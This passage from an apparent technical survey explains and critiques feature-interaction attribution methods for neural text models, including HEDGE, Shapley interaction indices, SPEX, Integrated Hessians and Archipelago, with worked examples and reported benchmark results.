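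HEDGE scores each span with a different formula. It pads everything outside the span and subtracts the probability of the most likely other class from that of the predicted class. With two classes, this score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the predicted class, so it ranks spans in the same order as their joint effects with padding as the baseline. HEDGE thus uses surpluses to build the tree and, in effect, joint effects to score it. It also gives the model each span without its context, which is risky, as the LSTM with reversed word labels showed.

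Chen and colleagues give an example of a positive review that BERT classified correctly and an LSTM did not. BERT's tree separated out "not a bad" at the first step and gave it a positive score. The LSTM's tree showed no interaction between "not" and "bad", and "bad" pushed the prediction towards negative.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out a flaw in HEDGE's objective. HEDGE cuts where the interaction score is lowest, but the score keeps its sign, so the lowest score may belong to a strong negative interaction rather than a weak one. For example, a three-word text might have the output OR(a,b) + c, where all three inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. Cutting between b and c separates parts that do not interact, with a surplus of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Cutting between a and b gives 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. HEDGE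 therefore separates a from b and keeps b with c, although only a and b interact. If AND replaces OR, HEDGE makes the right cut.

### HEDGE's results and a retest

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 20% of words and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. This measure is called AOPC, and a larger fall is better. They used film reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB. The comparison methods included leaving out one word at a time, sampled Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.

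| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.335 |
| CD | 0.384 | – | 0.495 | – |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.060 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.411 |

HEDGE came first throughout, usually by a small margin. Sampled Shapley values were often close behind but took about 200 times as much computation. These results do not test the hierarchy, however, because Chen and colleagues used only the scores of single words at the bottom of the tree.

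They tested phrases separately by taking the highest-scoring span, scattering its words at random through the rest of the sentence, and measuring how far the prediction fell. On the LSTM, it fell by an average of 0.020 for HEDGE's spans and 0.015 for ACD's on SST, and by 0.050 and 0.038 on IMDB. The difference is hard to interpret, because scattering a long span disturbs a sentence more than scattering a short one, and the test doesn't control for length. Scattering HEDGE's spans lowered BERT's predictions more, by 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB, which fits with BERT making more use of word order.

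In *Logic Traps*, Ju and colleagues retested HEDGE on a BERT model for SST and found that the ranking of methods depends on how the test removes words. When they deleted the top words, HEDGE scored 0.466, behind leaving one out (0.541) and a method called Marg (0.477). When they replaced the words with others that BERT considered likely, as Marg does to compute its scores, Marg came first with 0.391 and HEDGE last with 0.324. When they padded the words that each method considered unimportant, which resembles HEDGE's own scoring, HEDGE came first. In each test, the method whose scoring most resembled the test came first, so HEDGE's lead in the original experiments is weak evidence that its scores are more faithful.

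### Groups of words that are not neighbours

HEDGE, like ACD, only groups adjacent words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* that this restriction suits transformers badly, because attention compares all the words of a text directly. It also suits some tasks badly, such as natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies a second. One of their examples depends on matching "has a" in one sentence with "available" in the other.

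Their method, HE, works from the bottom up and merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are in the text. It starts from any existing attribution method A and measures how much removing each group changes the other's score:

φ(g₁, g₂) = |A(g₁) − A(g₁ with g₂ removed)| + |A(g₂) − A(g₂ with g₁ removed)|

Taking absolute values makes redundancy count as an interaction, which corrects the flaw in HEDGE. If A leaves out one group at a time, φ is twice the absolute surplus of the two groups with all the other words present. This score can miss redundancy among three or more words. If any one of three words is enough to make a review positive, removing two of them changes nothing, so φ is zero for every pair.

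Ju and colleagues tested HE on BERT models for SST and for MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They removed 10% or 20% of the words, choosing whole groups from the trees and either deleting the words or replacing them with padding. Averaged over these settings, the probability of the predicted class fell by 63.6 percentage points with the leave-one-out version of HE and 68.5 with the LIME version. The drop was 52.5 points for leave-one-out alone, 62.5 for LIME alone, 54.7 for HEDGE and 47.9 for ACD. A version of HE that could merge only adjacent groups did consistently worse than the full version. This is the best evidence against the adjacency restriction, because it is the only difference between the two versions. Ju and colleagues warn that the measure tends to favour methods that erase words.

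Without the restriction, the groups don't form a tree that a reader can draw over the sentence, so HE displays only the newly merged group at each level. HE must also compare every pair of groups, which takes about n² interaction scores for a text of n words.

*PE* (2024), by Chen, Li and colleagues, is mainly meant to make this faster. It maps BERT's word embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits tree structures. One mapping captures how words relate to the labels, and another captures their positions in the sentence's grammatical tree. Once these mappings are trained, PE builds the hierarchy with an algorithm similar to the one for a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the points of a graph with the smallest total edge weight. On Yelp reviews, PE took 2.2 seconds per text, compared with 16.2 and 20.4 for the two versions of HE and 70.3 for HEDGE.

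PE also does well on AOPC. On the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, deleting 20% of the words gave 0.352 for PE, 0.195 for the LIME version of HE and 0.134 for HEDGE. The leave-one-out version of HE scored 0.117, although it had scored 0.563 in the HE paper's test on SST, which also used deletion and a BERT model. This difference between the two papers is larger than any difference between methods within either paper, so the scores evidently depend heavily on the setup.

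PE presents its word scores as estimates of Shapley values, but it computes them as f(all words) − f(all words except one), which is the existing leave-one-out method. The paper justifies this shortcut by arguing that larger sets of words already include the contributions of smaller ones. The AND and OR units are simple counterexamples, because leave-one-out scores differ from Shapley values on both.

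Other work uses graphs or groups of words instead of trees. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) draws a directed graph, because one word may influence another's effect more than the reverse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) derives interactions between single tokens from attention weights, then uses a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks to combine them into interacting phrases. *CafGa* (2025) lets users choose the groups of words and reports how faithfully the resulting scores reflect the model.

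These choices of group are all hard to check on ordinary text because nobody knows which words the model combines. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to perfection on artificial languages with known grammars. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only under specific configurations.

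## Shapley values and interaction indices

HEDGE builds its trees with the Shapley interaction index, and PE presents its word scores as estimates of Shapley values. Both ideas come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players should divide what they earn together.

### Features as players

To turn a prediction into a game, we treat each feature as a player. The value v(S) of a set of features S is the model's output when only those features are present. The simplest way to make a feature absent is to give it its baseline value, so that v(S) is f with the features in S at their actual values and all others at the baseline. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

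φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds when it joins S.

The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Three are familiar from integrated gradients: completeness, linearity, and a score of zero for a feature that never changes the value (the dummy axiom). The fourth is symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set. The Shapley value also needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model. Because it measures each feature's effect in every context, saturation in one context doesn't hide the feature's effect in the others.

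Another way to write the value shows what happens to interactions. The Harsanyi dividend of a group is the part of the output that appears only when the whole group is present:

d(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

The dividend of a single feature is its effect alone, measured from the baseline output. The dividend of a pair is their surplus, and the dividend of three features is the part of their joint effect that the single effects and the pairs' surpluses leave unexplained. The Shapley value splits each dividend evenly among the features in its group. The earlier rule for two features, in which each gets its effect alone plus half the surplus, is the simplest case.

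SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, popularized this rule in machine learning. It built on *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which used "expectation Shapley" values to unify several existing methods. Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that give each feature a number and make the numbers add up to a set total, and singled out the Shapley value as the only one with certain further properties. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, the result depends on the choice of game. SHAP originally defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, which is hard to compute in practice.

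SHAP also came with KernelSHAP, a practical way to estimate the values. It runs the model on many partly masked inputs and fits a linear model to the outputs. A mask that keeps s of the n features gets a weight proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n,s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n,s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. The weights are highest for masks that keep very few features or nearly all of them. If the fit includes every mask and is forced to be exact for the empty and full inputs, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

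### One diagonal or n! paths along the edges

The baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature. Switching the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time traces a path along the edges of the box, and each order gives a different path. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all n! paths, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value therefore depends only on the model's outputs at the 2ⁿ corners, whereas integrated gradients depends only on the model's gradients along the diagonal, which meets the corners only at the baseline and the input.

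Integrated gradients is still related to the Shapley value, because it is the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to infinitely many players. Sarpong and Commey write out the two formulas and find them identical. We can see where the diagonal comes from by cutting each feature's move from baseline to actual value into m equal steps and treating each step as a player. With m = 1, this gives the ordinary Shapley value. With m = 1,000, by the time a random order has taken 30% of all steps, it will have taken about 30% of each feature's steps, so its path stays close to the diagonal.

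Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, turn this construction into an attribution method. They keep the Harsanyi dividends as they are but divide each one by playing the game of small steps inside it. For smooth models, they prove that the division approaches that of integrated gradients as m grows. Their example is x₁x₂² + x₃, going from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), where x₁ and x₂ share a dividend of 1. Working through their formula gives x₁ a share of 1/3 + 1/(6m). That is 1/2 with one step, 5/12 with two, and 1/3 in the limit, where x₂ gets 2/3 because it enters as a square. (At m = 50 the share is 0.337, slightly above the 0.333 that Belahcen and Mussard report.)

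The two methods differ here because of the squared term. They always agree on a sum of products in which no feature is raised to a power above one, because all the factors of a product grow at the same rate along the diagonal. They can also agree by symmetry, as on the AND and OR units at (1,1).

*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists the axioms for integrated gradients and for Baseline Shapley, the version of the Shapley value that replaces absent features with baseline values. The two methods share four axioms, and the fifth is proportionality for integrated gradients and demand monotonicity for Baseline Shapley. Demand monotonicity means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must never lower that feature's score. Integrated gradients breaks this rule on min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero. It gives x₁ a score of 1 at (1,3) but 0 at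 (4,3), because x₂ is now the smaller input. Between the same two points, the Baseline Shapley score of x₁ rises from 1/2 to 3/2. For a network's features, demand monotonicity seems easier to defend than proportionality.

Belahcen and Mussard prefer the diagonal because it shows which feature "enables" an interaction and which comes later and benefits from it. Their evidence for this is thin. The 1/3 and 2/3 split they call the ground truth is just the integral that their method is designed to approach. In a heart disease model, a rise in cholesterol, a lower maximum heart rate and a change in the heart trace share a dividend of 0.0103. The even split gives cholesterol +0.0034 and the new method gives it −0.0044. They call the positive value a sign error, although nothing outside the two methods shows which is right. The convergence theorem also doesn't cover this model, because it consists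 of decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

The practical difference is usually small. The new method ranked the features differently from the even split for 17 of 138 loan applicants (12.3%). In another test, Belahcen and Mussard turned an image of a 1 into a 7 by changing the top-ranked pixels first. The network's probability for 7 passed one half after four pixels with their method and after five with the even split.

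The method also needs meaningful intermediate values, which some features lack, such as whether a person has a checking account. For these features, Belahcen and Mussard mix the outputs at the two end points in proportion. When both features in a pair lack intermediate values, the mixture grows like a simple product and each feature again gets half of the interaction, so the path can affect the split only if at least one feature is a quantity.

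### DeepLIFT as a shortcut

DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over many baselines, usually taken from the training data. Its computation time hardly depends on the number of features, because DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass per baseline.

Averaging over baselines adds no error beyond that from the choice of baselines. If v(S) is the model's output averaged over several baselines, then by linearity its Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values for each baseline. Any remaining error comes from DeepLIFT's rules. These rules are exact for linear models, and RevealCancel is exact for a single neuron with one positive and one negative contribution. The rules are not exact when several unequal inputs together push a neuron past its threshold, as in the AND unit at (2,1). In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

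Averaging over baselines can also separate the AND and OR units, though only indirectly. Suppose we use all four combinations of 0 and 1 as baselines, with equal weight. At (1,1), DeepSHAP gives each input its exact Shapley value, which is 3/8 in the AND unit and 1/8 in the OR unit. The scores differ because the average output over the baselines is 1/4 for AND and 3/4 for OR, so the two inputs share a total of 3/4 in the AND unit and 1/4 in the OR unit. The scores still don't show whether the inputs work together.

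### Several values under one name

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the uniqueness of Shapley values is a weaker justification for an attribution method than its users believe. Researchers define the game in different ways, using one baseline, many baselines, or expected outputs, and the resulting "Shapley values" can be very different. Each is the unique fair division of its own game, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer one over another.

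They also show that some versions give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose a model returns a and ignores b, but in the data b always equals a, and both are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. At (1,1), let v(S) be the expected output given the features in S. The expected output is 1/2 if we know neither feature and 1 if we know either one, because b reveals a. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 1/4, and b gets half of the credit. With a baseline of (0,0), a gets all the credit.

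Users of the expected-output version can reply that b does help predict the output. Crediting b is correct if the question is what information in the data predicts the model's answer, but wrong if the question is what the model computes, or what would happen if someone changed b and left a alone. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this error, because b changes the value of the game even though it never changes the model's output.

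Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley and prove a uniqueness result for it that concerns attributions of the model itself instead of an abstract game. Baseline Shapley answers the complaint about unused features, but users must still choose a baseline. Someone who prefers proportionality to demand monotonicity could also accept the proof and still use integrated gradients.

### Three ways to score a pair

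Scoring interactions adds a further choice. The natural version of completeness for interactions, called interaction efficiency, requires the scores of all groups up to some maximum size ℓ to add up to the total change in output. Combined with linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, it still leaves many possible indices. The three best-known ones narrow the choice in different ways:

- The Shapley interaction index gives up interaction efficiency. In its place it has a recursive axiom, under which the score of a pair {i, j} is i's Shapley value when j is always present minus its value when j is always absent.
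- The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues keeps interaction efficiency and adds an interaction distribution axiom. If an effect needs more than ℓ features, all of it goes to groups of exactly ℓ features and none to smaller groups.
- *Faith-Shap* also keeps interaction efficiency, but requires the scores to be the best possible approximation of the game. For every set of features, the scores of all the groups inside it should add up to nearly the set's value. The errors have the same weights as in KernelSHAP, and with ℓ = 1 the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

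In terms of dividends, the formulas for a group S are:

| Index | Score of S |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Σ over T ⊇ S of d(T) / (\|T\| − \|S\| + 1) |
| Shapley-Taylor, \|S\| < ℓ | d(S) |
| Shapley-Taylor, \|S\| = ℓ | Σ over T ⊇ S of d(T) / C(\|T\|, ℓ) |
| Faith-Shap | d(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−\|S\|) × \|S\|/(ℓ+\|S\|) × C(ℓ, \|S\|) × Σ over T ⊃ S with \|T\| > ℓ of d(T) × C(\|T\|−1, ℓ) / C(\|T\|+ℓ−1, ℓ+\|S\|) |

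With two features there is no larger group whose dividend needs dividing, so all three indices give the pair its surplus. They first disagree about pairs when there are three features. The simplest case is the product abc at (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros. The output is 1 if all three features are on and 0 otherwise, so the only dividend is d({a,b,c}) = 1. If we score groups of up to two features, the results are:

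| | AND: each input, pair | OR: each input, pair | abc: each input, each pair | abc: sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2, +1 | 1/2, −1 | 1/3, 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, +1 | 1, −1 | 0, 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0, +1 | 1, −1 | −1/6, 1/2 | 1 |

The scores of the Shapley interaction index add up to 5/2 although the output is only 1, because the scores of the single features already add up to 1 and the pair scores are added to that. Shapley-Taylor divides the output evenly among the three pairs. Faith-Shap gives each single feature a negative score, although no feature lowers the output.

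The negative scores make sense only as part of a fit, because no scores for single features and pairs can reproduce abc exactly. Shapley-Taylor's scores predict 0 with one feature on, which is correct, but 1/3 with two on, where the correct value is 0. Faith-Shap's scores predict −1/6 with one on and +1/6 with two, which halves the total squared error. They are therefore a better compact approximation of the model, but a score of −1/6 does not mean that the feature counts against the output.

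The choice of index can also change the sign of an interaction. *Faith-Shap* describes a job for 11 people that needs at least two of them. One person alone earns nothing, and a team of s ≥ 2 people earns s − p × C(s,2), where p is the chance that any given pair fails to cooperate. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. All three average the surplus of two people over the teams they could join, but with different weights. If nobody else is working, the surplus is 1.9, since two people can do the job and one can't. Shapley-Taylor gives this case a weight of 18%, the Shapley interaction index 10% and Faith-Shap 4.5%.

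*Faith-Shap* treats a score of about −p as correct, because adding people to a large team brings diminishing returns. That is reasonable for a manager with ten people already at work, but the positive score is more useful to someone deciding whether to start. Neither index is wrong about the game, but a pair score is hard to interpret without knowing which contexts dominate its average.

### The cost of trying every set

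Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of features. That takes about a million runs of the model for 20 features, and is impossible in practice for a text of 100 words. Shapley values are therefore usually estimated by adding the features in random orders and averaging what each one adds, but the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders. In the AND unit, b adds 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 1/2. An estimate from 100 sampled orders has a standard error of 0.05, and reducing that to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders.

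Measuring interactions also multiplies the number of scores. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, and the standard methods list every group up to the chosen size. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that existing interaction methods could handle only about 20 features. To handle more, a method has to find the few groups that matter without listing the rest.

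### SPEX: finding the few interactions that matter

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that a language model's output on masked versions of a text depends mainly on a small number of groups of words. It describes the outputs with a Fourier transform for on-off features. The building blocks are parity functions, one for each group, which equal +1 when an even number of the group's features are on and −1 when an odd number are. Every function of n on-off features is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parity functions. For the two units, writing p for parity:

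AND = 1/4 − 1/4 p(a) − 1/4 p(b) + 1/4 p(a,b)

OR = 3/4 − 1/4 p(a) − 1/4 p(b) − 1/4 p(a,b)

The last coefficient is a quarter of the surplus, so its sign distinguishes the units. Shapley values and all the indices above can be computed from the coefficients with simple formulas.

Dividends are easier to read than Fourier coefficients, but they amplify noise. The dividend of five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so small irregularities in those outputs accumulate. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the outputs, so the irregularities tend to cancel.

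The search works like decoding a message sent over a noisy line:

1. SPEX chooses a structured set of masks, for which the 2ⁿ coefficients collapse into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient. It does this with three different random groupings.
2. It repeats the queries with certain features flipped from on to off or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the flip involves an odd number of its features. The pattern of sign changes therefore identifies the group, much as a fingerprint would. The flips come from an error-correcting code, which allows SPEX to recover the group even if noise has corrupted a few of the signs.
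3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the sums that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, and the process repeats until it finds no more.

The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The main experiments used 21,504 queries for texts with 12 to 36 features, 31,488 for texts with 93 to 215, and 43,008 for texts with 974 to 1,992.

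To test the result, Kang and colleagues predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks of each text. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For the AND unit, the best possible sum of separate scores for a and b reaches an R² of 2/3, and including the pair raises it to 1. The table compares SPEX with three methods that score single features: LIME, SHAP, and the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every set of other features equal weight.

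| Texts | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |

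Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and a language model with three billion parameters for the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP.

SPEX beats the single-feature methods at every length, and for the longest reviews it uses about 82 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words. Its perfect score for the shortest reviews means little, because a text with 14 words has only 16,384 possible masks, fewer than the query budget, so one could try them all. Exhaustive interaction methods do about as well as SPEX on texts short enough for them to run. On HotpotQA texts with 16 to 31 sentences, an index that scores all groups of up to three sentences reached 0.72 and SPEX reached 0.67.

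SHAP does very poorly mostly because it is ill-suited to the test. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, Shapley values have to add up to the full output and aren't meant to predict the output on random masks. Those masks remove about half of the words. In a 300-word review, almost all masks keep between 125 and 175 words, so a high R² describes the model's behavior on badly damaged reviews, which may differ from its behavior on intact ones.

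One of the case studies includes a more direct check. Kang and colleagues rewrote the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. The last sentence adds that pulling it may cause strain, since you haven't yet stretched. A small Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that many words in the last sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer, including a three-word interaction in "you haven't yet". This is surprising, because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever, but accuracy rose to 20.8% when they deleted it. For GPT-4o mini, they found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both appearances of "trolley". They suggest that the model had memorised the original puzzle. This is plausible, but they report no similar test of it.

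### ProxySPEX: fewer queries through hierarchy

Tens of thousands of queries per text are too many to run on a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that important interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs and single words inside it usually have large ones too.

They checked this on 20 examples from each of two tasks, film reviews and image captions. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from its group and counted how often the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. It was more than 80% of the time. Part of this comes from the Fourier transform itself. A pure three-way product such as abc has a single dividend, but in the Fourier basis it has eight coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of {a,b,c}. It would score 100% on this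 test even though it contains no separate interaction between two features. The finding justifies the search strategy, but it isn't evidence that language models build large interactions out of smaller ones.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient boosted trees to imitate its outputs. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Trees suit hierarchies because they add one feature at a time to a combination that already helps. An exact algorithm then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, and about 200 of them keep nearly all of the accuracy.

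Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX on two tasks, and ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the queries. For 100 features, their experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, while they estimated that SPEX would need around 20,000. ProxySPEX was only about three times faster on the film reviews and five times faster on the captions, because training the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a sparse linear model that scores only single features. LASSO stopped improving as the number of queries grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, as we would expect if LASSO's remaining error came from interactions.

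The same procedure can score parts of a model instead of parts of a text. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its accuracy on history questions. They used the fitted scores to decide which heads to keep. Models pruned with ProxySPEX answered more held-out questions correctly than models pruned with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random choices. This is stronger evidence than a high R² on random masks, because it tests whether the particular subsets chosen using the scores work well on new questions.

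Both methods can fail when their assumptions don't hold. SPEX assumes that a small number of coefficients are large. If a model responds only when ten particular words are all present, the effect is instead spread over 1,024 coefficients, each 1/1,024 of its size, and only about one random mask in a thousand keeps all ten words. ProxySPEX has trouble with interactions between features whose smaller subsets have no effects of their own. Its boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five features and no effects from subsets of those groups. Checking R² on new masks would reveal such a failure if the missed interaction affects the output for many of those masks, but not if it is as rare as the ten-word one.

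## Should an interaction score measure the surplus or the joint effect?

The Shapley-based indices score a pair of features by its surplus, averaged over sets of the other features. HEDGE's phrase scores are closer to the joint effect. The surplus leaves out what each feature does alone, so it can have the opposite sign from the joint effect. In 2020, two research groups disagreed about which one an explanation should report. Janizek and colleagues proposed Integrated Hessians, whose pair scores are a kind of surplus. Tsang and colleagues responded with Archipelago, which uses the surplus to find interactions and the joint effect to score them.

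### Integrated gradients applied to itself

Integrated gradients gives feature i a score φᵢ(x) that depends on the input x. Janizek and colleagues noticed that this score is itself a differentiable function, so we can apply integrated gradients to it and ask how much of i's score is due to feature j. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

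The second derivative measures how fast the gradient for one feature changes as the other feature changes. (The matrix of all second derivatives is called the Hessian, hence the name.) The factor αβ comes from the chain rule, because moving the input moves a point partway along the path only a fraction as far.

The scores fill a square grid with a row and a column for each feature. Each pair has two equal cells, Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ. The diagonal cells, Γᵢᵢ, have an extra term with the ordinary gradient. Because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, row i adds up to φᵢ, the integrated gradients score of feature i, and the whole grid adds up to f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues call the second property interaction completeness. They read Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of feature i because it is what remains of φᵢ after subtracting the feature's interactions. If a feature interacts with nothing, Γᵢᵢ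 equals φᵢ.

ReLU networks need an extra step. They consist of flat pieces joined at bends, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bends, where it doesn't exist. Points sampled along the path almost never land exactly on a bend, and the method would find no interactions at all. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth function called softplus:

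softplus(x) = (1/k) × ln(1 + e^(kx))

A larger k makes the curve more like a ReLU but squeezes the second derivative into a narrower peak, which takes more points to measure. For a network with one layer, the paper's upper bound on the number of points grows with k². In practice, fewer than 300 points were enough, and often about 50. The network needs no retraining.

### How much of an interaction reaches the pair

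The following calculations are original to this text. They use a baseline of (0,0) and give the values that the scores approach as softplus gets sharper. The exclusive-or function is a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

| Function | Input | Main effects | Each of the pair's two cells | True surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND unit | (1,1) | 0.33, 0.33 | +0.17 | +1 |
| OR unit | (1,1) | 0.67, 0.67 | −0.17 | −1 |
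| Exclusive or | (1,1) | 0.35, 0.35 | −0.35 | −2 |
| x₁x₂ | (1,1) | 0.25, 0.25 | +0.25 | +1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1,3) | 1, 0 | 0 | +1 |

In the AND unit, both inputs equal s = αβ along the path, and the ReLU bends at s = 1/2, where the second derivative becomes a spike in the limit. The spike has an area of 1/2 with respect to s because the ReLU's input, 2s − 1, changes twice as fast as s. In the double integral, s has a density of −ln(s), which is ln 2 at the spike. Multiplying the factor αβ = 1/2 by the density and the area gives 1/2 × ln 2 × 1/2 = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. The OR unit bends the other way and gives −0.17.

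The signs are therefore correct for both units, which integrated gradients alone cannot tell apart. Janizek and colleagues make the same point with exclusive or, where Integrated Hessians gives "both on" a negative interaction that distinguishes it from "both off". In the version above, each input's score of 0 splits into a main effect of 0.35 and an interaction of −0.35, which shows that the two contributions cancel. The Hessian at the input alone would not show this, because the function has no curvature there.

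The sizes are harder to interpret. Neither input of the AND unit has any effect alone, yet the main effects account for 0.65 of the output and the pair's two cells for only 0.35. For the product x₁x₂, half of the output counts as main effects. This breaks a principle in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) that if a function consists purely of an interaction between two features, every other group of features, including each feature alone, should score zero. In their survey, Tsang and colleagues describe Γᵢᵢ as more like a residual than a main effect.

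With the minimum, the interaction score approaches zero as k grows. The function bends where x₁ = x₂, and the path from (0,0) to (1,3) touches that line only at the baseline, where αβ is zero. The pair's cell is about 0.12 at k = 10 and 0.02 at k = 100. A user would see one important feature and no interaction, even though setting either input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A score near zero from Integrated Hessians is therefore weak evidence that two features don't interact.

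### Archipelago finds interactions first and scores them afterwards

Tsang and colleagues object to using one number both to detect an interaction and to say how it contributes to the prediction. Archipelago has a separate part for each job. The detector, ArchDetect, computes the surplus of features i and j while holding all other features fixed:

D = f(i and j on) − f(only i on) − f(only j on) + f(neither on)

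It does this in two contexts, one with all other features at their actual values and one with all of them at the baseline. The strength of the interaction is the average of the two squares:

½ × [D(others actual)² + D(others at baseline)²]

The full formula also divides D by the distances the two features move, which Tsang and colleagues set to 1 for text and images. The method needs only the model's outputs, not second derivatives, so it works on networks with ReLUs.

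ArchDetect uses both contexts because an interaction may show up in only one of them. Suppose a network recognises a cat only if the image contains an ear, a nose and fur. With the fur at its baseline, adding the ear and nose has no effect, so D is 0. With the fur present, D is 1. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) expresses D in terms of dividends. D is the pair's own dividend when the other features are at the baseline, and the sum of the dividends of every group that contains the pair when they are present.

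For 20 features, using two contexts takes 422 model runs instead of about a million, because many pairs share the same runs. Tsang and colleagues found that adding a third context hardly changed which pairs ranked highest for either a text model or an image model.

ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs. If it finds "not" with "bad" and "bad" with "movie", it forms the group {not, bad, movie}. Any interaction among three features implies an interaction in each pair of them, so merging keeps a larger interaction in one group if the detector has found its pairs. But merging can also group three features that have no three-way interaction, such as a, b and c in ab + bc. In a real network almost every pair interacts slightly, so merging them all would put the whole input in one group. Users therefore keep only the few strongest pairs. Tsang and colleagues used the top three pairs for sentences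 and the top five for chest X-rays, and *H-Sets* (2026), which uses Archipelago as a comparison method on images, fixes the number of groups at five.

The scoring part, ArchAttribute, gives each group I its joint effect:

φ(I) = f(I at actual values, all else at baseline) − f(baseline)

For both the AND unit and the OR unit, this is 1 − 0 = 1. ArchDetect also gives the two units the same strength, because squaring turns the OR unit's −1 into +1. The runs Archipelago has already made are enough to tell the units apart, since ArchAttribute would give each single input 0 in the AND unit and 1 in the OR unit. But Archipelago merges the two inputs into one group, so its output doesn't include those scores.

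### Completeness depends on finding the right groups

Tsang and colleagues prove that ArchAttribute's scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) if the groups don't overlap or interact. The model is then a sum of separate functions, one per group. Switching on one group changes only that group's function, so the changes add up to the total.

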